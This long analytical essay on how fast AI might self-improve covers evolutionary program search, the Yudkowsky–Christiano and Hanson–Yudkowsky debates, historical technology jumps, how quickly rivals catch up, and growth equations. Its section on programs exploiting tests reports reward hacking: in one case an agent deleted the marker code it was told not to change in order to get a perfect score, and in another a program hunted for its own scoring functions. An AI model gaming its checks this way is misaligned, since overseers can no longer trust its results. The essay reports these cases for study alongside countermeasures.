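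It is less clear whether the gains persist over many rounds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, progress soon levelled off when the first agent made all the changes, while the full system was still finding better agents late in the run. AlphaEvolve also did worse when it started from the same program each time instead of building on earlier ones. But *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) compared evolutionary search with repeated fresh attempts by the same model, using the same number of tokens. Evolution was ahead by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It was ahead by 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points so that no three form a very small triangle. Editing a good program kept producing improvements on that problem, while a fresh attempt did almost as well on the other four tasks.

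These results weaken the argument that computers can simply run evolution faster. If a fresh attempt does nearly as well as one refined over many generations, most of the success comes from knowledge already in the model, and a better model will help more than extra generations. The speed of this kind of search then depends largely on how fast the models improve.

### When programs exploit the test

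All these systems need a test that a computer can run and that is hard to pass without doing the task. Mathematics and programming offer many such tests, but much of natural science requires physical experiments. Novikov and colleagues regard the need for an automatic test as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

A test that looks sensible can still reward the wrong thing. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a task in which programs had to balance the work among the "experts", or specialized parts, of a language model. One program scored well by giving 97% of the experts no weight. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), programs had to decide which items a language model should keep in a limited memory, but the test did not check that they kept the right number. The researchers fixed the test after the search exposed this gap. In a longer run,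 they reported the program from round 1,073 as the result because a later one, from round 1,264, had exploited the test in another way.

Selection can let one successful exploit dominate a whole search. In the comparison by tokens, the worst run on a scheduling task produced 69 top-scoring programs that all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. A program without the exploit that was slightly better than its parent would have had little chance of becoming a parent.

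Researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they had never run. The code added special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so the test treated markers in the model's own text as a sign that the agent had made up the result. One agent earned a perfect score of 2 by removing the code that added the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The best solution that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The cheating agent resembles the Eurisko heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

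Even when researchers try to keep the test out of a program's reach, a capable model may still find it. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), programs had to plan the movement of data between cloud computers. One program searched the running software for the functions that would score it, then tried to use them to choose among its own plans. Genuine solutions generally scored about 0.01 at most, so the researchers threw out anything above 0.015. That cutoff is reasonable for one experiment, but a self-improvement loop that used the same rule would also throw out any real breakthrough that scored above it.

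A second AI can instead inspect the code for cheating. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), does this with every candidate that passes the test and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) used a similar check while training a model to do machine-learning engineering. Earlier versions of the model had learned to shuffle a sample answer file and submit it, so the researchers gave such attempts a negative score. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that GPT-5 caught essentially all the clear cases of cheating in short contest problems, with one false alarm. It adds that other researchers have had less success with larger bodies of code, which are closer to what a self-improving AI would have to inspect.

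Restricting what the program may change also helps reduce cheating, but it can limit progress. *Let the Barbarians In* reports more frequent and subtler cheating when models may rewrite whole files instead of making small edits. AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication when it could change only one part of the code.

People still do much of the work of building reliable tests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An AI that could do this well would remove a large obstacle to a fast takeoff. But the most important test in a self-improvement loop is whether a new system is better at AI research, and the most direct way to test that is to have it do research, which is slow. A short benchmark is much faster, but the search may then produce systems that are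 good at the benchmark and little better at research.

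## Human evolution as evidence for a sudden jump

Natural selection is the only search known to have produced a mind that can do research, and the last part of that search, from apes to people, took a few million years. Yudkowsky has long argued that this is evidence for a fast takeoff.

### The hominid argument

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much more capable a mind becomes for a given amount of work on improving it, and whether that return falls as the mind gets better. His argument from human ancestry goes roughly as follows:

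1. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout the period, by random mutation and recombination, without foresight.
2. In about five million years it led from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people, whose brains are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.
3. If each improvement in thinking had been much harder to find than the last, the later stages would have taken far longer than the earlier ones, or would have needed far larger brains.
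4. Neither happened, so the returns on better cognition didn't fall sharply on the way to human level.
5. Nobody knows of a reason why they should start to fall sharply just above it.
6. Natural selection worked no better as brains improved, but an AI that improves its own design can use each gain to look for the next.
7. Once such an AI is good enough to get started, it should therefore improve faster and faster.

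Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between ape and human brains lies in how they work, so the fourfold increase in size is not the main evidence. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced people much sooner if size had been enough. By his dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to become modern humans. He admits nobody can show that the two stages brought equal improvements.

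His argument from energy does not depend on that comparison. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking were of little benefit, selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system, and brains would shrink. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy for most of the period. This may not have remained true, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people.

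Another possibility is that selection on brains became much stronger, so that each gain took far more selection than the one before. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and in a population of N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With N = 10,000 and an advantage of 1%, the chance is 2% and the spread takes about 1,800 generations. Reducing the advantage to 0.1% lowers the chance to 0.2% and lengthens the spread to about 18,000 generations. If later mutations had brought much smaller advantages, evolution would have nearly stopped.

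But an advantage in offspring doesn't measure a gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if people preferred clever mates, a tiny gain in ability could have brought a large gain in offspring. His evidence makes steeply falling returns unlikely up to human level, though it comes from a single lineage and may be biased by the observer selection effect. The fifth step rests only on the lack of a known reason to doubt it. Returns that held up over five million years also don't show whether an AI would take days or decades to improve.

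Human evolution also suggests that ability can jump. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee with the step from chimpanzee to human. Each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. Enlarging AI models might similarly bring modest gains many times and then one enormous gain. Alexander also compares the timescales. The seven million years between chimpanzees and people are 1.4% of the 500 million since animal life diversified, and the same share of the history of AI research is about a year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and it is, because AI research need not keep pace with evolution.

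### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Christiano generally expects a slightly worse version to come before every transformative system and have nearly as large an effect, because investors have a reason to fund the smaller step first. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have justified raising half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world. That earlier investment would be justified by six months of enormous profits.

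Apes look like an exception, because they are slightly less capable than people but did not build a slightly less capable civilization. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but there was little selection pressure for such changes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". Alexander compares the situation to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, although its products are no better.

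Suppose selection makes 100 small improvements to a species every million years, and one of them happens to help with toolmaking. Then the animals' way of life changes so that tools become important, and 30 of every 100 improvements help with toolmaking. The skill now improves 30 times as fast, although selection is no stronger and improvements are no easier to find. An AI developer that already puts half its effort into making its systems useful could at most double that share.

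Yudkowsky had accepted part of this in 2013. He thought it almost certain that selection had shifted toward brains during human evolution, and that this alone could explain why brain growth seems to have sped up. Both men may therefore be right. The returns on better cognition may have held up throughout, and results may have changed suddenly because selection began to favor an ability it had previously done little to improve. In that case, human evolution is still evidence against steeply falling returns, but it is poor evidence that AI will improve suddenly.

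Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the point in a written exchange. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever selection was favouring, a fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape's brain into one that can learn nuclear physics. He argued that selection for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals had been enough to produce this ability, so small design changes with very wide effects must be possible, and AI developers might come across one too.

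A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* agrees that such changes probably existed, and says the question is whether AI developers would overlook them. Developers seem unlikely to neglect for long anything that visibly improves their products. Christiano's reply therefore deals well with neglected abilities, but less well with thresholds like the one in Avida, where the hardest function never evolved when researchers rewarded only that function.

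### How much culture explains

People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but no person could have done it alone. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and language lets people build on what others have learned. If these two facts account for most of the difference in achievement, individual brains may have improved only modestly, and the enormous gains came from crossing a threshold in social learning.

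In a simple model of how such a threshold could work, again with illustrative figures, each generation discovers one new technique and passes on a fixed share of those it knows.

| Share passed on | Techniques known in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | No limit (10,000 after 10,000 generations) |

People in the last row are no better at discovering things than those in the first. A small improvement in teaching or memory makes a very large difference once most knowledge survives from one generation to the next.

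Yudkowsky considered this explanation in 2013 and thought that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Accumulating knowledge requires minds that can grasp it, so nobody can neatly divide the credit between culture and brains. He suggested people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, because AIs could copy whole skills to one another instead of explaining them. But he recognized that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit.

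He asked why, if the benefit came only once, the printing press seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing had. Some evidence suggests that printing changed the pace. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies, reports that the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after printing began. So better communication may bring benefits more than once, though the number of books is only a rough measure of knowledge.

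Language models learn from human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge human culture has accumulated. They don't have to cross the social-learning threshold when they reach human level. If crossing that threshold made human progress so sudden, the same cause can't produce a jump in AI at that point.

Some people expect a different kind of jump, called a "sharp left turn". They argue that evolution built human minds, which then gained abilities much faster than evolution could add them, and that training might likewise build something inside an AI that outpaces the training process. Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. One reason to doubt it is that genes carry almost nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, so before culture, most of what an animal learned was lost when it died. Developers can already keep a trained model, copy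 it and train it further, so they have no comparable loss of learning left to fix.

Copying gives AI an advantage over human culture. Every scientist spends many years learning what others already know, whereas a new copy of a model starts with everything the original learned. Once one copy had made a discovery and developers had added it to the model, a million copies could use it. That could make progress above human level very fast, but it is less clear why the benefit should arrive suddenly, since developers can already copy weaker models.

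In 2021 Yudkowsky granted that training on large datasets might follow a smoother path than evolution had. He wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He still expected developers to find deeper generality eventually, and saw no reason why shallow systems should transform the economy first.

### The 2021 exchange

Before the two men talked, Yudkowsky wrote a reply to each section of Christiano's post. He accepted that every powerful system has precursors but denied that they need to have much effect. He pointed out that nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He argued that a small change in technology can greatly increase what a system can do, and that even a small increase in capability can have a large effect on the world. He added that regulation may hide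 gradual progress, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if trials and approval take months.

They disagreed most directly about self-improvement. Christiano had written that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear reactor, where each neutron leads on average to k new ones. If the reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 10,000 rounds there are practically none left if k is 0.999, but about 22 million if k is 1.001. The gap between mediocre and great self-improvement might therefore last a month or even an hour.

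The reactor illustrates a threshold, but it is a poor guide to how fast growth is once the threshold is crossed. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled only every two minutes, because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. According to Yudkowsky's own 2013 account, the same k without that delay would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Alexander adds that AI research has no equivalent of lost neutrons, so any AI that can reliably improve itself is already past the threshold in some sense.

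Christiano argued that if AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, it should overtake people's contribution when AI is about as fast as they are. It would be odd for AI to remain behind until it could double its abilities in ten seconds. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, as in the faster version of Good's chain, even this gradual takeoff could be over within a year.

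Yudkowsky answered by asking when in human prehistory intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. This doesn't refute the argument, because if human thought began slower than evolution and is now faster, it must have passed evolution's speed at some point, even if nobody can date it. Christiano did allow one route to a hard takeoff, which he thought very likely if people refused for some unrelated reason to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

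They then looked for predictions on which they differed, and mostly failed to find any:

- **Coding assistants.** Yudkowsky thought OpenAI's Codex had appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it still wasn't useful, and expected assistants to get gradually better and to speed up programming a great deal before superintelligence. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that they would improve.
- **The game of Go.** Christiano expected playing strength to follow a fairly regular curve once spending on research was taken into account. Yudkowsky had no strong prediction.
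- **The rate of AI progress.** Christiano proposed tracking how much computing a fixed task requires. Yudkowsky said this would be interesting to know, but doubted that it bore on anything important.
- **Investment.** Christiano expected trillions of dollars to go into AI and computer hardware before takeoff, enough to fill the gaps that make sudden advances possible. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but wanted something they could check sooner.

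Three months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano found they could bet on whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. Alexander hadn't worked out how this related to takeoff, but thought a win would be slight evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

The search failed largely because Yudkowsky also expected steady progress before a sudden jump. Years of smooth improvement are therefore only weak evidence for Christiano's view. But they do not support the claim that a jump lies ahead either. Yudkowsky's case for a jump relied heavily on other examples of sudden change, such as nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aircraft, and people can check how common such examples are.

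### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts collected cases that its researchers or others thought might have been discontinuous, and kept those for which it could find usable data. It studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It called a discontinuity "large" if the jump was worth at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and "robust" if the researchers judged that it clearly broke the earlier trend.

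| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the discovery of a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. The largest jump on Yudkowsky's list of examples, the first nuclear weapons, was real. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

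Gradual progress caused some of the jumps. Aircraft improved steadily after 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a 1903 aircraft with enough range would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the first non-stop crossing in 1919, aircraft were about four times as fast as liners. AI could jump in the same way if it improved steadily at research but couldn't work unsupervised until it became reliable enough. Anyone who tracked both reliability and research skill would have some warning.

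Whether something counts as a sudden jump can also depend on which past trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accounts for this.

Some of the results favour Christiano. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. That fits his view that progress is smoother in whatever people care most about, though Grace leaves it open whether greater effort makes jumps rarer. The two AI trends were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and accuracy in an image-recognition contest. Neither had a jump of even ten years, though the earlier trend in the contest covered only two years.

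AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but this is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because it deliberately looked for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately identifies "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of these would pass a closer check, the share is 8%, which the author suspects is still too high.

The estimated chance of a sudden jump in AI also depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per new data point. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which gives a 1% chance over ten years. It also found that 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. If AI sets 20 new records on some measure in those ten years, that rate gives a 25% chance of at least one jump. The yearly figure is probably too low for a field that advances quickly, because it averages over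 long periods when little happened.

Years are an awkward unit for measuring jumps in AI. If an ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about 1,000, and a hundred-year jump by about 10³⁰. The study excludes jumps smaller than ten years, so it would miss a two-year jump, which at that pace would suddenly make an AI four times as capable.

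## Whether gains stay in one project or spread through the economy

A sudden gain in AI ability would matter most if one company had it to itself. If its rivals could match the gain within weeks, the whole industry would move ahead together. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated which was more likely in a series of 2008 posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

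### UberTool

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that help improve one another. It asks investors for millions to improve the tools repeatedly. It plans to keep the main results to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

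The plan depends heavily on speed. Suppose UberTool starts with a thousandth of the world's productive capacity, and the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. If UberTool grows by 30% a year, it has to keep its secrets for about 30 years before it catches up with the rest of the world. If it doubles every month, it needs to keep them for only ten months.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet these tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

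Hanson thought Engelbart was missing more than a few key ideas, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use them. Hanson then asked why a single AI or a small team of AIs should succeed with a plan that looks hopeless for UberTool.

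### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky replied that no earlier tool had done much to improve the mind that designed it. He called the brain a "protected" level because human inventions don't change its design. Even the discoverer of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, couldn't rewrite his own brain to follow it. An AI that could change its whole design, which Yudkowsky called a seed AI, would have no protected level.

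He also described several ways steady effort can produce sudden progress. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a cascade is a chain of different developments, each making the next more likely. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, the same step repeats and its output becomes the next input, as in the Chicago reactor. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI's progress couldn't be that regular, because it can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

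An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier, as calculus did. One insight often leads to another, but nobody can repeat Newton's discovery to get a calculus twice as powerful. Recursion, which matters most for the UberTool question, happens when an improvement also improves whatever produced it.

Engelbart's tools did little to help people build better tools. Yudkowsky guessed that they made people about 10% better at that kind of work. If each improvement leads to another a tenth as large, the gains soon become negligible, as in the slower version of Good's chain, and total about 11%. Yudkowsky wrote that the result might have been very different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

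Hanson thought 10% was much too low for modern office tools, and asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive. But a higher figure alone wouldn't make UberTool's plan work. If each gain led to another nine-tenths as large, an initial gain of 10% would lead to a total gain that leveled off at 100%.

Hanson's better objection was that Yudkowsky had a theory of how fast abilities would grow but had not yet said what it implied about who would share in the growth. Cascades and cycles can occur across a whole economy. Insight fits Yudkowsky's case better, since programmers who understood something important about intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those who didn't. But a single important idea is easy to pass on, and a rival may need to hire only one person who knows it.

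### Hanson's case for sharing

Hanson asked what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead, starting with makers of ordinary products such as lawnmowers. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices than when it depends on many minor ones. Rivals keep up more easily when they can find out what the leader is doing, and common standards help them use what they learn. Trade also spreads the gains, because a company that buys parts from others shares its success with them.

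Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson didn't see why AIs would have more of this kind of advantage than teams of human toolmakers.

Past innovations differ greatly in how widely their benefits spread. The ancestor of all known life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other form of life, whereas large populations shared in the growth from farming and industry. Hanson attributed the wider sharing mainly to information leaking more easily. Even so, the gains were shared very unevenly, and industrial countries conquered much of the rest of the world.

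Hanson expected growth to be fast. He divides history into growth modes, long periods of steady exponential growth separated by rare, sudden changes to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four such changes: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. From their pattern he estimated that another might already be due, would take a few years at most, and would leave the economy doubling every week to month. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

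Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than about whether the gains would stay in one project. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. He also thought that simulations of human brains would probably come before hand-coded AI. Today's leading systems are neither hand-coded nor brain simulations, but the question of who shares in the gains applies to them too.

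Yudkowsky distrusted extrapolating from the growth modes because the cause of the trend may change. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe the economy would double in about seven years. If it were an AI that redesigned itself, he thought growth might not be limited to doubling once a month. Hanson answered that his estimate covered whatever invention came next, and that he was uncertain which inventions would bring which rates.

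Hanson treats farming itself as the important change, while Yudkowsky gives more credit to the writing and specialized work that followed. One of Kokotajlo's two sudden doublings of world output began around the start of farming, and the other came as writing was appearing, so the historical data give each view some support but don't settle which is right.

Hanson's forecasts about growth and sharing are also in some tension, because a given delay leaves followers further behind when the leader grows faster. If industrial economies double every 15 years, one that starts 50 years late is about a tenth as large as the leader. If the leader doubles every month, a four-month delay leaves followers a sixteenth as large. If it doubles every week, the same delay leaves them less than a hundred-thousandth as large. For both forecasts to be right, information would have to leak much faster than it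 did in the past.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same questions in person in June 2011, and Hanson wrote about them again in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. By the mid-2020s, enough companies were competing in AI that researchers could measure how closely they followed one another.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lead on that index passed between OpenAI and Google four times in seven months.

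| Released | Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so nobody can be sure which company was ahead in a given month. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was also within a point and a half of the lead in February 2026. At least among released models, no company was far ahead of the others.

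Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are somewhat further behind. Between January and late May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three months in the period from January 2023 to October 2025. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

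The four-month figure relies on a lenient test for catching up. Epoch repeatedly recalculated the scores from resampled data, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model's actual score has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

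Tests of particular abilities show similar or slightly longer lags for open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months for cyber tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare.

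Open models have also become good enough to compete for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. This is good evidence for Hanson's view that advances leak from one project to others, but it comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

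### What could keep gains in one company

The measured lags may be shorter than the real ones. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. Its data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system called AI co-mathematician, which has no score on the index. Open models also tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers focus more on doing well on public ones.

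The cost of computing is another obstacle to gains spreading. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI companies use most of their computing for experiments, so a company with more computing can test more ideas as well as train larger models. A poorer company can try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the output of the leader's models.

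Epoch doubts that poorer companies will consistently invent better methods, since richer ones also have excellent researchers. Poorer companies can copy the leader's methods, but this takes time, especially when the leader publishes few details. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need another three months to train a model with it.

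Training on a stronger model's output, loosely called distillation, seems to help most. Epoch tentatively guesses that it reduces the computing needed by several times, but less than tenfold. It works less well for small models. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics test, while a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's output solved 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. The method also fails if the leader doesn't let anyone outside use its best model.

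Trained models also complicate Hanson's argument about small insights. A model stores a great many of these insights together, as numbers in a set of files. Anyone who obtains the files gets all the insights at once, and a company that keeps the files secure can withhold them all.

### When the leader speeds up

A lag of the same length leaves rivals further behind when progress is faster. Suppose rivals reach each level of ability four months after the leader. At today's pace, they are four months of progress behind. Now suppose AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, but the lag stays at four months. The table counts progress in months at today's pace, starting from the leader's position when the speed-up begins.

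| Months since the speed-up | Leader | Rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −3 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | −2 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The gap stops growing after four months because the rivals then start to repeat the leader's faster progress. By then they are forty months of progress behind, although they still trail by only four months on the calendar. Forty months is slightly more than the time between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

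The gap becomes this large only if copying doesn't speed up along with the leader's research. If AI also made copying ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to about twelve days and the gap would stay at four months of progress. Such a speedup is plausible, since an AI that can invent a method should often be able to reconstruct one from a paper or a product. But if a training run of fixed length took up three of the four months and only the remaining month shrank, the lag would be 3.1 months and the gap would reach 31 months of progress.

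A leader that needed three months for every training run, as its rivals did, would have trouble moving ten times as fast. For a very large gap to open, something has to hold back the rivals without holding back the leader. Computing power could do this if the leader had enough to finish in nine days a run that took its rivals three months. Secrecy could do it too, if rivals learned too little to be useful from departing staff, published papers and the models' output. Rivals would also have to lack access to the leader's best AI, since anyone who can rent it can use it to speed up their own research.

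Epoch AI thinks leading companies get a perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive advantage from using their own AI for research, and that this will probably change in the next few years. A company that wanted to keep such an advantage would have a reason to stop selling access to its best models. If it did, it would be following UberTool's plan, and would have to persuade investors to pay for computing that customers now help to fund.

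## The growth equation and the strength of the feedback

How far a company can pull ahead by using its own AI for research depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Bostrom's formula expresses this as the effort going in divided by the difficulty of further gains:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The formula can't predict anything until somebody measures both terms, and neither has a natural unit. If a system improves by 10 points in a month, its optimization power may have been 10 and its recalcitrance 1, or its optimization power may have been 100 and its recalcitrance 10.

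The formula allows several kinds of growth, so a forecast also needs an assumption about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system gets better. Suppose the system does all its own research, so that effort is proportional to its ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever ability doubles, ability rises by the same amount every month. If it halves whenever ability doubles, ability reaches infinity at a finite date.

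Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because a human-level AI that could read very fast would learn a great deal from the internet. But developers have already used up much of that gain by training language models on a large part of the internet while the models were still well below human level. Developers tend to take easy gains as soon as a system can use them, so few may be left when AI reaches human level.

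### Jones's equation

Economists have a version of the formula with terms they can estimate. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain the growth of technology, and several researchers have since applied it to AI. Let A be software efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to get the same ability from half the computing. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

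Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ / A^β

This equation has the same form as Bostrom's, with L^λ as the optimization power and A^β as the recalcitrance. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one about 1.4 times as hard, so a fixed number of human researchers would progress more and more slowly. Jones attributed steady growth to a continuing rise in the number of researchers.

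AI changes this because better software supplies more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so L = C·A. (This assumes that the discoveries that make AI cheaper to train also make it cheaper to run.) The growth rate becomes:

(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the effort by 2^λ and the difficulty by 2^β, so progress speeds up if the returns ratio, λ/β, is above 1.

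Papers on this subject define r differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for 1 + λ − β, while much of the other literature uses it for the returns ratio, λ/β. Both quantities equal 1 when λ = β, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, Ord's r is 1.5 and the returns ratio is 2.

Ord also points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the number of AI copies keeps growing but the copies need not get any smarter. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. That is reasonable if nothing else holds the extra AI researchers back.

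### Three cases

The table shows what the equation implies for three illustrative pairs of values. In each case the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| λ | β | Returns ratio | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
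| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 2.1 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 10 months | 67 months | Never |

Nobody expects software to become infinitely efficient, and the equation will stop applying when software gets close to some limit. Ord also shows that growth can't approach infinity unless the loop time, which is the time it takes to build each better successor, shrinks toward zero.

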